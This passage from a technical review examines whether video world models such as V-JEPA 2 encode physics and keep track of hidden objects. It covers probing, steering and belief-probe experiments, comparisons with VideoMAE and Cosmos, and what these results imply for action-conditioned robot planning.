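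### Giving the predictor a different layer

These ablations show how the encoder builds its features, but not whether the predictor uses them. The predictor released with V-JEPA 2 receives the encoder's final output, where the IntPhys probes do worse than at the middle layers. Joseph and co-workers therefore trained a separate ViT-L predictor from scratch on each layer's features and tested each one on the IntPhys surprise task. Predictors trained on features from the middle third of the layers did best.

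This is the study's closest test of whether the model uses the information, because the score comes from prediction error rather than a probe. The result suggests that the final layers discard or rearrange something that would help the predictor. But a predictor trained on the first layer also did well, although a probe on that layer performs near chance, so the new predictor can apparently work out much of what it needs by itself. A probe's accuracy on a layer is therefore a poor guide to what a predictor can do with that layer's features.

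### Steering the features

Steering means adding something to a network's features to push it towards a chosen answer. Joseph and co-workers altered layer 8 of ViT-L so that balls moving in eight different directions would all register as moving at 90°. They checked the result with a probe trained on separate videos. Its readings were on average 82.9° from the target before steering, and 11.9° after the researchers changed the features along the weights of 20 successive direction probes. With five probes or fewer, the gap stayed above 50°.

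The result confirms that direction is spread over many dimensions. However, the researchers probed the same layer they had altered and never passed the altered features to the predictor, so the result does not show whether the model uses this information. To test that, they would need to give the predictor the altered features and check whether the ball's predicted position changes.

The same problem undermines *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, in which Nahid Alam reports controlling the physical judgement of a small 12-layer VideoMAE, not V-JEPA. Alam trained a linear probe on 216 IntPhys videos, scaled its weight vector w to length 1, and added α times the result to every token in layer 5. At α = 5, the average probability of "impossible" on 72 test videos rose from 0.595 to 1. At α = −5, it fell to almost 0.

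The probe that measured this change is the one that supplied the direction. If its score is s = w·h + b, adding αw/‖w‖ to the features gives

new s = s + α‖w‖

A large enough α will therefore produce any verdict, whatever the features contain and whether or not VideoMAE uses them. Alam also found that adding the vector at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and took this as a sign that the physics is located in layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layer 6, so changes at later layers could not have affected the reading.

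The probe's accuracy was 69.8% at the first layer and 70.1% at layer 5, which gives little sign of a jump like the one in V-JEPA 2. When a probe scored below 50% on the validation videos, Alam reversed its sign and reported the corrected accuracy. Under this rule, a probe that guessed at random on 72 videos would average about 55%. Alam attributes the scores below 50% to having too few videos for the number of features, but they may also come from splitting the data by video. If a test video's near-identical partner is in the training set with the opposite label, the probe will tend to get the test video wrong.

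Alam also reports that the directions for continuity and solidity are nearly perpendicular, at 86.1° apart. By Riochet and colleagues' labels, these principles are actually shape constancy and continuity, so the experiment does not test whether VideoMAE represents solidity. Even with the right labels, the angle would not show that the network represents the two principles separately, because Alam fitted the probes on the 64 main dimensions of the features, and two random directions in a space of that size are about 84° apart on average.

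### How colour and physics change the features

Hristov and colleagues measured how much V-JEPA 2's features change when a video changes. Using the same 57 IntPhys 2 scenes as for their probes, they compared the averaged features of each clip with those of its recoloured or darkened versions, and compared matched possible and impossible clips in the same way. Raw distances aren't comparable across layers, so they divided each distance by the median distance between unrelated videos at that layer.

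| Change | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hue shifted by 90° | 57% | 8.0% |
| Brightness reduced | 211% | 7.7% |
| Objects recoloured | 61% | 9.0% |
| Possible to impossible | 0.7% | 2.1% |

At the first layer, a shift in hue moves the features more than half as far as switching to an unrelated video does, but by the last layer it moves them only 8% as far. The difference between possible and impossible clips triples from the first layer to the last, but at the last layer it is still only about a quarter the size of the hue effect. VideoMAEv2 also becomes less sensitive to hue, from 125% to 3.4%, so the drop in sensitivity is not specific to feature prediction. In VideoMAEv2, the difference between possible and impossible clips hardly grows, from 0.5% to 0.6%.

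The linear probes recognised these changes in appearance almost perfectly, even at a layer where hue shifts had shrunk to 26% of the typical distance. A linear probe can detect a change more easily if the shift points the same way in every scene. To measure this, Hristov and colleagues scaled every shift to length 1 and averaged them. The average has length 1 if all the shifts point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out. Three quarters of the way through V-JEPA 2, the average had length 0.78 for hue shifts but only 0.12 for shifts from possible to impossible clips, compared with 0.07 for randomly matched clips. V-JEPA 2 has hardly any common direction for "impossible" on this benchmark, which fits the linear probe's modest accuracy.

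Hristov and colleagues also measured how much of the physical difference lies in the four dimensions that best capture changes in appearance. The share falls from 40% at the first layer to 6% at the last, though not steadily. Four random dimensions would capture about 0.3%, so physics and appearance still overlap far more than they would by chance in the features the predictor receives.

They then tested whether these distances help explain V-JEPA 2's prediction error in the experiment with the ball and the platform. They fitted a regression to predict how much higher the error would be for the impossible clip than for the possible one. With only the type of scene and simple visual statistics as inputs, the regression reached an R² of 0.771. Adding distances between the encoder's final features raised it to 0.774, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Adding distances from some earlier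 layers made the regression worse.

The regression is linear and uses only a few summary distances, so it could miss a more complicated relationship between the features and the error. Xie and Alanwar compared the encoder and the predictor directly. A probe can detect from V-JEPA 2's encoder whether a closed box contains a ball, with at least 91% accuracy, but once the box has been closed for half a second, it finds the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

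## Whether the predictor keeps an object that has gone out of sight

A surprise score averages prediction error over a whole scene, so it can't show whether V-JEPA 2's predictor still places a hidden ball where it should be. Xie and Alanwar's belief probe measures whether the prediction for the hidden region alone is nearer to "object present" or "object absent". They use "belief" only as a name for the nearer answer.

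### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden region

Xie and Alanwar rendered scenes in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed, while up to four rectangles move elsewhere. At a set frame the ball either carries on or vanishes. The two versions are identical up to that frame, and afterwards they differ only in the band along the ball's path. Each test has four steps:

1. The researchers remove the band's tokens from that frame onwards. The encoder receives about half a second with the ball in view, and after that only the rest of the scene.
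2. The predictor fills in features for the missing tokens.
3. The encoder processes both complete versions, which gives features for the band with the ball and without it.
4. The researchers take the tokens around the place where the ball should be and check which version's features are nearer to the prediction, by L1 distance.

The visible part of the scene is the same in both versions, so the predictor's only evidence for "present" is in the earlier frames. The researchers repeat the comparison for every 0.27-second tubelet and report the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction is closer to "present". The scenes cover every combination of four ball sizes, three rectangle counts and five random seeds.

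They also report how much nearer the prediction is. If ẑ is the prediction, the signed distance is

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Suppose the region has four features, and each is 0 without the ball and 1 with it. A prediction of 0.4 for every feature is 1.6 away from "absent" and 2.4 away from "present", so e = (1.6 − 2.4)/4 = −0.2 and the scene counts as "absent". Raising the prediction to 0.6 for every feature gives e = +0.2, so a modest change in the prediction can switch the decision to "present".

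### What the released model keeps

A prediction may be closer to "present" even if the model has no memory of the ball, so Xie and Alanwar added three comparisons. In the never-rendered control, the mask is the same but the scene never contains a ball, so every "present" result is due to bias. In the exit control, a ball on the same row leaves the picture just as the mask begins, so the model has seen a ball but nothing suggests that one is in the hidden region. The copy-last-view baseline replaces the predictor's output with the encoder's features from the last visible moment, which is what a model would produce if it only repeated its last view.

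The table gives the share of scenes that read as "present" for the middle-sized model, ViT-H, grouped by how long ago the ball was last visible.

| | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Never rendered | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Last view copied | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
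| Never rendered | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Last view copied | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The share of scenes in which the moving ball is read as present falls from 92% to zero within a single tubelet. The 92% partly reflects bias, since the result is also "present" in 30% of scenes that never had a ball. The stationary ball lasts longer. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H keeps it in 41% of scenes on average, but copying the last view would keep it in 97%.

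A larger network does no better. ViT-g, the largest, falls from 98% to 17% on the moving ball in one step, and it keeps a stationary ball in only 13% of scenes. The size of the ball also hardly matters, since ViT-H loses a moving ball with a radius of 32 pixels about as often as one with a radius of 4.

In a further test, the researchers left the last four frames of the band visible, with the ball in them. The predictor's input then showed the ball on both sides of the gap, so it could have interpolated. Its predictions inside the gap barely changed, and only the last hidden tubelet, right next to the visible frames, moved from 0% to 15%. The predictor seems to fill in a hidden place mainly from its nearest visible neighbours.

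In the hardest version, an opaque box closes over the ball, moves or stays put, and then opens. The predictor has to predict what the open box contains. When the box moves, the prediction reads as "present" in 5% of scenes after half a second, 2% after one second and none later. When the box stays put, the figure never exceeds 17%. Copying the features of the last view isn't enough here, because that view shows a closed box, and the copied features read as "present" in only about a third of scenes.

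### The encoder has the information

The predictor loses the ball in the box even though its input still contains the information. A linear probe can read the box's contents from the encoder's tokens 3.5 seconds after the box closes, and the predictor receives those same tokens, but the same probe almost never detects the ball in the predictor's output. The encoder's result isn't memory in the usual sense, because the encoder processes all 32 frames at once and the tokens of the closed box can draw on earlier frames that show the ball going in.

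The predictor might store the ball in a form that the encoder's probe can't detect. A new probe, trained on the predictor's output to test this, distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from both controls with at least 99% accuracy. The predictor's output therefore depends on what happened before the box closed, but it lacks the features that the encoder produces for a ball in that place. The new probe may be detecting something other than a retained ball, because the scenes already look different before the box closes.

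The encoder also loses the object when a real hand closes around it. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to open palms in first-person video and tried to decode the coin from the hand's tokens. Accuracy was 75% to 89% while the palm was open and 56% to 59% after the hand closed.

### The trace behind an "absent"

For the moving ball, ViT-H's average signed distance is +0.014 in the first tubelet and −0.030 in the next. This drop of 0.044 is enough to lower the share of "present" results from 92% to 0%. If the predictor kept no information about the ball, the second value should match the never-rendered control, at −0.094. The average for the moving ball stays above the control at every time point up to 3.47 seconds.

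The signed distance is a poor measure of how much of the ball remains in the prediction, because errors unrelated to the ball pull it towards zero. In the four-feature example, if the prediction is 0.9 for each feature, then e = 0.8. Adding an error of 3 to two of the features and subtracting 3 from the other two changes the prediction to (3.9, −2.1, 3.9, −2.1). This is 12 away from both "absent" and "present", so e = 0, even though the average is still 0.9.

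Xie and Alanwar therefore also measured how far the prediction lies along the line from "absent" (0) to "present" (1), which ignores errors at right angles to that line:

α = ⟨ẑ − z_absent, z_present − z_absent⟩ / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

In the example, α is 0.9 before and after the errors. For the moving ball in ViT-H:

| | α at 0.53 s | α at 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Never rendered | 0.14 | 0.13 |
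| Last view copied | 0.87 | 0.53 |

After half a second, the prediction is 0.29 above the control and the copied view is 0.73 above it, so the prediction keeps about 40% of what the copy retains. For a ball in a moving box, it keeps 41% after half a second and 14% after three seconds. For the moving ball, the exit control gives nearly the same values as the never-rendered control, so the trace is tied to the ball's expected position and doesn't just show that the scene once contained a ball.

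"Lost" therefore describes the decision, not the information. The L1 loss could also produce a trace below the midpoint if the predictor gives the ball less than an even chance of being at that spot. But nobody knows how α relates to that chance, so an α of 0.43 can't be read as a 43% chance. Xie and Alanwar suggest calibrating the probe on a predictor whose correct probabilities are known, but they haven't done so. They lead with the decision because it is what anyone using the predictor's output would get.

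### How much depends on the question

The belief probe hides only a narrow band of the frame, whereas V-JEPA 2's training masks hide about 90% of the clip. To match the training conditions more closely, Xie and Alanwar hid a block ahead of the ball in every frame and let the ball approach it in full view for 2.1 seconds. The result for ViT-H was "present" in 52% of scenes one tubelet after the ball had entered the block, and in at most 30% after that.

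They also hid a random 90% of the rest of the scene, apart from the ball's approach. This changed the result for ViT-H:

| Tubelet after entry | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 0.80 s | 1.07 s | 1.33 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block hidden | 100% | 52% | 30% | 22% | 13% | 3% |
| Block and 90% of the rest hidden | 100% | 87% | 95% | 87% | 90% | 27% |

When little else is visible, ViT-H keeps the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but ViT-L and ViT-g still lose it within 0.3 seconds. The ViT-H result fits Xie and Alanwar's suggestion that the predictor needs little information from the past while the surroundings are visible. It may also explain how ViT-H can score 84.2% on IntPhys but fail the belief probe, since the surprise test hides everything after the context, including the surroundings. It is unclear why the other two sizes behave differently.

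The evidence is also limited because every curve comes from one renderer, with one row and one speed. With 60 scenes per point, a share near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. A higher frame rate lets ViT-H keep the moving ball slightly longer, to about 0.27 seconds. Xie and Alanwar haven't run the two-world test on real video of objects going out of sight, and they tested neither V-JEPA 2.1 nor the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions as input.

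### Training the predictor to expect the ball

If the encoder already supplies the information, the predictor might need only a little training to use it. Xie and Alanwar froze the encoder and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on newly rendered scenes with boxes. In most batches, the mask covered the inside of a box after the box had opened, so the predictor could lower its loss only by inferring from earlier frames whether a ball had gone in.

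This raised the share of "present" for a ball in a box to 100% at every hiding time up to 2.93 seconds, while the controls stayed at 0% to 2%. This score is unsurprising because the test scenes come from the same renderer as the training scenes. With natural video as the background, the share was 85% to 97%.

The new expectation also largely persisted when later frames contradicted it. When the last frames of a scene without a box showed that the ball was gone, the retrained predictor still placed the ball in the gap in 65% to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. In the same test, the final frames did change the predictions of a predictor trained on natural video with masks that begin partway through the clip. At 0.8 seconds, its predictions indicated that the ball was present in 63% of scenes when nothing was revealed, and in 5% when the final frames showed an empty band.

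Continued training on ordinary video can also help, even with the kind of mask V-JEPA 2 already uses. Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-L's encoder and predictor for another 16,000 steps with masks that last for the whole clip. The share of "present" results for a moving ball after 0.8 seconds rose from 2% to 82–90% across three runs, one of which used only 2,435 internet-style clips. These models still lost a stationary ball most of the time. When Xie and Alanwar added masks that begin partway through a clip, along with some box scenes, the model kept the stationary ball but tended to leave a moving ball frozen where it was last seen.

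So feature prediction itself doesn't cause V-JEPA 2 to lose hidden objects. The researchers can't yet say which part of their training setup made the difference, because their clips, masking ratio and starting point for the target encoder all differed from those in Meta's original training.

### Why a better IntPhys score is weak evidence of permanence

The 3,000 steps with boxes also raised ViT-H's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether this gain reflected learned object permanence, Xie and Alanwar trained another predictor without the masks over the opened boxes. They also ran the belief probe on the predictors trained on motionless scenes and on randomly jumping objects.

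| Extra training for ViT-H | IntPhys | Moving ball at 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% | At most 17% |
| Box scenes with box masks | 93.3% | – | 100% |
| The same scenes without box masks | 94.3% | 88% | At most 30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% | At most 30% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 58% | At most 30% |

A model's IntPhys score is not much help in guessing which of the hidden objects tested here its predictor keeps. The predictor trained without box masks scores as high on IntPhys as the one trained with them, but it doesn't keep a ball hidden in a box. The predictor trained on motionless scenes scores almost the same as the one trained on moving objects, yet it usually loses a moving ball. The predictor trained on random jumps scores lower than the one trained on motionless scenes but does better on the moving ball. The order of the IntPhys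 scores also changes with the scoring rule.

The two measures diverged further in an experiment with real hands. Xie and Alanwar first trained only the predictor, on clips of closing hands with and without an added coin. It learned a shortcut and predicted a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin was gone before the hand closed. They then trained the encoder too, and included clips in which the coin disappears early. On eight held-out events, the model predicted a coin whenever the hand had closed over one and never when the coin had disappeared beforehand. But two training runs with this method scored 27.2% and 30.6% on IntPhys, far below chance.

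Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that their belief probe can't separate learned permanence from other effects of training. After training on the scenes with jumping objects, where no object stays in place from one frame to the next, the predictor still kept a stationary ball in 88% to 100% of test scenes. It may have learned to copy the background, which does stay the same, or have adapted to the look of the renderer. A different renderer or real video would be a better test.

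### A memory for V-JEPA 2

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, took another approach to the same problem by adding a small memory to V-JEPA 2's predictor, which they left unchanged. The memory holds 196 tokens from the context, 96 of them from its earliest part. Twelve extra tokens, called memory registers, read from the memory after the predictor's fourth and eighth layers, and the predictor's ordinary attention then spreads what they have read. The researchers trained only these additions, about 3 million parameters, to predict features on 14,000 videos from the Physion benchmark.

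HERA is meant to get the predictor to use the early part of its context, which the closed-box results suggest V-JEPA 2 fails to do. It doesn't give the model information from further in the past, since its store contains only material from the context that the predictor already receives.

On the main set of IntPhys 2, HERA raised the accuracy of the largest V-JEPA 2 model from 52.57% to 54.35%, or from 266 to 275 correct out of 506 pairs. Removing either the memory registers or a second group of added tokens reduced the number correct by only two. Other memory designs with the same training gained one to five pairs. None of these differences is large enough to show that the memory works as intended.

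Yuan, Cao and colleagues emphasize the subgroup results more. With a fixed camera, accuracy on immutability rose from 46.2% to 63.5%, or from 24 to 33 correct pairs out of 52. Over all fixed-camera videos, the gain was 17 pairs, almost twice the gain on the whole benchmark. Either the model got worse when the camera moved, or the difference comes from the scoring, which picks the best context length separately for each subgroup. Xie and Alanwar's box training, which worked well on their own scenes, didn't improve the IntPhys 2 score.

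### VideoMAE and Cosmos on the same scenes

To test VideoMAE, the pixel predictor, Xie and Alanwar compared its reconstruction of the hidden band with the pixels of each version. They first had to give the ball a chequered texture, because VideoMAE's targets are normalised within each patch. A plain ball produced so little variation that the test returned "present" even when the ball had never been visible.

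With the textured ball, the readout for the larger VideoMAE model was "present" in 35% of scenes in the first tubelet, 27% in the second and 3% in the third. Nearly all of these "present" readouts came from scenes with the largest ball. The figures for V-JEPA 2 ViT-H were 83%, 5% and 12%. V-JEPA 2 does better in the first tubelet, but neither model keeps a moving ball after that, so this test gives little reason to prefer predicting features over predicting pixels.

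Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, assigns probabilities to compressed codes for the next 1.07 seconds of video. The researchers closed a box over a ball and calculated how much higher the log-probability was that the box would open to show the ball than that it would open empty. They then subtracted the same difference for a control scene. The result, in nats, measures the model's memory of the ball. A value of 20 nats means that the odds of the ball over an empty box are e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times higher than in the control.

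| Box | Hidden for | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

Cosmos predicts that the ball is still inside the stationary box, but V-JEPA 2 does not. Neither model tracks a ball that a box carries away. The exit control shows that with the moving box, Cosmos predicts only that a ball is somewhere in the scene. The first control alone would suggest that Cosmos tracks the ball in both boxes.

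This comparison uses only 30 scenes per condition, at a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained on. Xie and Alanwar can't explain why the last value is so clearly negative. Log-probabilities and feature distances are also different measurements, so the results don't show which model has the better memory overall.

### Events that continue out of view

Many things change while they are hidden, unlike a ball that stays in a box, and several groups tested in 2026 whether video generators continue an event that the camera no longer shows. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 23 generators, none of them a JEPA, produce scenes such as a cat jumping onto a bed. The camera turns away during the event and then returns. By then the cat should be on the bed, but a generator may show it still on the floor, duplicated or missing.

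Lu and colleagues collected 9,600 videos, but only 2,073 of them showed an object that left the picture and came back clearly enough to judge. The generators with the best-looking videos often didn't show the object leaving and returning. Hailuo 2.3 had the highest score for correct positions while the object was visible, yet the object left and returned in only 6% of its videos. Gen3C, which reuses a stored 3D record of the scene, made videos in which the object returned 73% of the time. Its average score for the returned object's state was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

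When a model failed, the object typically came back in the state it was in when the camera moved away. Changes that happen on the spot, such as an object folding or tipping over, were harder than changes of place (Gen3C scored 0.56 and 0.71, respectively). A stored record of the scene doesn't help with changes that happen after the record is made. After Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2 with masks that begin partway through a clip, it made a similar error, leaving the moving ball where it was last visible.

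A language model assigned these scores by answering yes-or-no questions about each video, and Lu and colleagues checked it against 2,547 human judgments. *World Observer* (2026) objects that this kind of scoring can assess whether a returning object looks natural but not where it really went while out of view. This matters most in crowded scenes, where several positions would look plausible.

Video generators also have to carry out an instruction before anyone can see whether they have kept a hidden object. *Do Video Generators Track the World Across Segments?* (2026) describes a test in which a person drops an apple into a box and a second clip must show what is inside. Some generators showed an empty box, and others never tilted the box towards the camera. *Execution Before Memory* (2026) warns that a single score does not separate these two failures. The belief probe avoids this problem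 because the researchers supply both outcomes.

Joonghyuk Shin and co-workers study a harder form of hidden state in *Can Video World Models Track Unobserved World States?* (2026). Their Video Shell Game tests whether a model can follow swaps it doesn't see. Someone hides an object under one of several identical containers and then swaps the containers. The model has to update the object's position after each swap, because copying the last view gives the wrong answer.

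Citing this research, *The Role of Recurrent Memory in Event-Based Vision* (2026) notes that success can depend on how a model updates its memory at each step. Under standard assumptions about computation, a model with a fixed number of layers that updates each number in its memory separately can't solve some tasks of this kind at every sequence length. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) instead gives a language model a memory that it carries forward through the video.

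Training on suitable examples can also teach a generator to follow a moving container. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) presents PWM-WROP, a generator trained to do this. In one example, a ball sits under a cup on a turntable, which carries the cup to the back. The generated video then shows the same cup being lifted, with the ball beneath it. In another example, Gemini Omni Flash, which had no such training, turned three balls into four while they were out of sight.

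## What the tests say about planning

V-JEPA 2's predictor soon loses track of a ball after a box closes over it. This could matter for a robot that uses the model to decide how to move, because an object it has to avoid or pick up may be out of sight. Whether the robot takes hidden objects into account depends on how the model chooses actions, so a high surprise-test score doesn't guarantee that it will.

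### From predicting features to choosing actions

V-JEPA 2's own predictor can't compare possible actions because it receives no information about them. Assran and colleagues therefore built V-JEPA 2-AC by freezing the largest encoder and training a new, action-conditioned predictor on video of a robot arm. The video comes from Droid, a collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka arm by remote control. The researchers used less than 62 hours of it, including failed attempts, without labels for the task or its outcome.

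Each training clip has 16 frames and lasts four seconds. The encoder processes each frame separately, as a still image. Seven numbers describe the gripper in each frame: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor uses the frames, gripper states and actions so far to predict the features of the next frame, and training reduces the L1 distance between this prediction and the features that the encoder computes for that frame. A second loss term trains the predictor to continue from its own prediction for one step, as it must when planning several moves ahead.

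To plan, the robot needs a picture of the goal, such as one of the gripper holding a cup. Let z be the features of the current camera frame, s the current state of the gripper and z_goal the features of the goal image. The cost of a sequence of T actions is

Cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

P stands for the predicted features after the last action. The planner looks for the cheapest actions with the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeated sampling:

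1. Draw 800 random actions from a normal distribution.
2. Predict the next frame's features for each action and compute the cost.
3. Take the 10 cheapest actions and shift the distribution to match their mean and spread.
4. After 10 rounds of this, carry out the action at the centre of the distribution.
5. Take a new picture and start again.

In the tests with objects, the robot planned only one move ahead (a planning horizon T of 1), and a move covered at most about 13 cm. Longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time, and a single action already took 16 seconds to compute.

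Planning one move ahead isn't enough for picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else. The researchers, rather than the model, therefore divided the task into stages by supplying three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The robot worked toward each image in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps.

### Results on real robots

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training video. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations, after training Octo further on all of Droid. The success rates are averages over ten trials in each laboratory.

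| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per task, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. V-JEPA 2-AC's lead on most tasks is too large to be noise, but small differences between tasks mean little. The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp, so the trials probably also differed in difficulty.

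In one of the laboratories, the researchers also planned with a version of the video generator Cosmos that they had trained on Droid. With it, the robot reached the target position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples, so the comparison reflects its speed as well as the quality of its predictions.

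The cost function is only a rough guide to the right movement. In one reaching task, the correct action was to move 10 cm, but the cost was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. The robot can still reach its target because it takes a new picture and corrects itself after every move. The results also depend on the camera's position. The model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and the direction it infers rotates as the camera moves around the table. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one.

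V-JEPA 2-AC can therefore guide a robot to handle objects in view. None of the tasks tested whether the robot would remember an object it could no longer see.

### Four premises

The argument from "the model is surprised by impossible events" to "the model plans with knowledge of objects" needs four premises:

1. The predictor that responds to impossible events is the one that plans.
2. This predictor keeps objects that have gone out of sight.
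3. The cost of a plan depends on those objects.
4. What the predictor has learned about objects still holds when the robot acts on them.

The surprise tests measured the error of the observer predictor, which has 22 million parameters and learned from ordinary video. For V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues replaced it with an action-conditioned predictor of about 300 million parameters, trained only on Droid. The two systems share only the encoder, so surprise scores are relevant to planning only insofar as they reflect the encoder's features.

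The encoder also receives different input in planning than in most of the tests. In the surprise tests and most probing experiments, it processes several frames together, so a probe could still detect a ball seconds after a box had closed over it. In V-JEPA 2-AC, it processes one frame at a time, so two identical pictures of a closed box get identical features, whether or not there is a ball inside.

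Any memory of the ball would have to come from the action-conditioned predictor, which Xie and Alanwar did not probe. Their finding that the observer predictor loses hidden objects may not apply to it. The action-conditioned predictor has to predict the whole next frame from earlier ones, so it can't fill in a hidden region from the surroundings at the same instant, as the observer predictor seems to do. During training it can also attend to every earlier frame in the clip, including those from before the box closed.

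However, two features of the design make it harder for the system to keep track of a hidden ball. First, the training target for a frame with a closed box contains no information about the ball, so remembering the ball lowers the loss only if the ball reappears before the four-second clip ends. Second, the cost formula starts from only the current frame. If the box is already closed in that frame, the planner's input is the same whether or not the ball is inside. The planner could also pass earlier frames to the predictor, but a test would have to show that the predictor uses them.

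### A cup behind a box

Suppose a cup stands behind a box, where the camera can't see it, and the goal image shows the gripper on the far side of the box. In one plan, the gripper moves low and knocks the cup off the table. In another, it rises over the cup. Both plans end with the gripper in the same place, at a feature distance of 2 from the goal. If the prediction and the goal differ in whether a cup is present, that adds 3 to the distance.

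| Where the features include the cup | Cost of the plan that hits it | Cost of the plan that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | 2 |
| In the prediction and the goal | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Only in the prediction | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

If the prediction omits the cup, the two plans get the same score, so nothing favors the one that avoids it. A predictor with perfect memory would not be enough to solve this, because the features of the goal image would have to include the cup too, and V-JEPA 2-AC computes them from a single picture in which the box hides it. If only the prediction includes the cup, a cup left standing counts as a difference from the goal, and knocking it off the table improves the plan's score.

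A collision might push the box aside or send the cup rolling into view, and the cost would rise if the predictor captured this. But the formula measures only the distance after the last action, so an accident along the way affects the cost only if it changes the final predicted features.

*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) points out that the designers of every joint-embedding world model deployed so far have written its cost function by hand after training. (A world model predicts what will happen next, often in response to an action.) V-JEPA 2-AC's cost function is a distance, and nothing in the model's training therefore makes that distance give more weight to a cup than to a patch of table that covers as many tokens. The paper proposes a predictor that scores a plan with the same objective it was trained on, which removes the need for a separate distance.

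### Wrong actions and changed colours

The remaining premise is that what a predictor has learned about objects still holds when a robot acts on them. For V-JEPA 2-AC, the most direct evidence is a pair of predicted sequences. Assran and colleagues gave the predictor the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open, and trained a decoder to turn the predicted features into pictures. In the pictures, the cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed where it was when the gripper was open. They take this as a sign of a reasonable understanding of intuitive physics. The predictor evidently distinguishes holding the cup from moving near it, but this is one example with the cup in view.

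Hristov and colleagues ran larger tests on three other action-conditioned models. LeWorldModel is a small network with 15 million parameters that learns its encoder and predictor together. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM train a predictor on the frozen features of DINOv2, an image encoder. The team tested all three models on PushT, a simple simulated task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block into position. They also tested LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, another simple simulated task, in which a dot moves from one room to another through a door.

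The researchers kept the video the same and changed only the action they gave the predictor. Reversing the action raised every model's average prediction error over 256 episodes per task, so the models do use the action. But a reversed action mainly puts the dot in the wrong place, and TwoRoom has no other object to move. The test shows that the models have learned how the dot's movements change the picture, but it doesn't show whether they have learned how solid objects respond to a push.

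Colour changes also raised the error. In one PushT comparison, Hristov and colleagues matched a 60-degree hue shift to a wrong action so that both changed the pixels by a similar amount.

| Model | Rise in error from the wrong action | Rise in error from the hue shift |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.0031 | 0.0498 |
| JEPA-WM | 0.0028 | 0.0174 |

The hue shift raised the error about 16 times as much as the change in the action test did in DINO-WM, and 6 times as much in JEPA-WM. These rises have different baselines because the hue test used a still scene and the action test a moving one. Moving scenes already have a higher error, so the absolute error was higher in the action test. Matching two changes in pixels also doesn't make them equally hard to predict. The comparison still shows that these models' errors, like the observer model's, respond to more than physics. Hristov and colleagues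 rate the evidence that the errors track physical possibility as insufficient for all three models.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, report a more favourable result from a surprise test of their own model. They compared ordinary sequences from PushT, TwoRoom and OGBench-Cube (a simulated robot arm moving a cube) with ones in which an object suddenly changed colour or jumped to a random place. The jumps raised LeWorldModel's error significantly in all three environments. The colour changes raised it less, and not significantly.

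Colour may still affect the model even though the test found no significant effect, and Hristov and colleagues did find a colour effect in the same model. The result also depends on the choice of colour. In PushT the dot is blue, and recolouring the block in the same blue raised the error more than recolouring it orange did in 233 of 256 episodes. Colour may help the model tell the dot from the block, in which case some sensitivity to it is useful.

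The jumps in the LeWorldModel test happen in plain view, so they provide no evidence about hidden objects. When the dot that the actions control jumps, the test is also much like giving the model a wrong action, because the dot ends up somewhere the action would not have taken it.

### Surprise and planning in the same models

Maes and colleagues tested both surprise and planning in LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the older PLDM, which, like LeWorldModel, learns its own encoder. Their results allow a rough comparison between surprise and planning, though they did not set out to relate the two.

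| Task | Models whose error rose significantly when objects jumped | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | All three | PLDM and DINO-WM did better than LeWorldModel |
| PushT | All three | LeWorldModel 96%, DINO-WM 92%, PLDM 78% |
| OGBench-Cube | LeWorldModel; PLDM not consistently; DINO-WM not at all | DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel |

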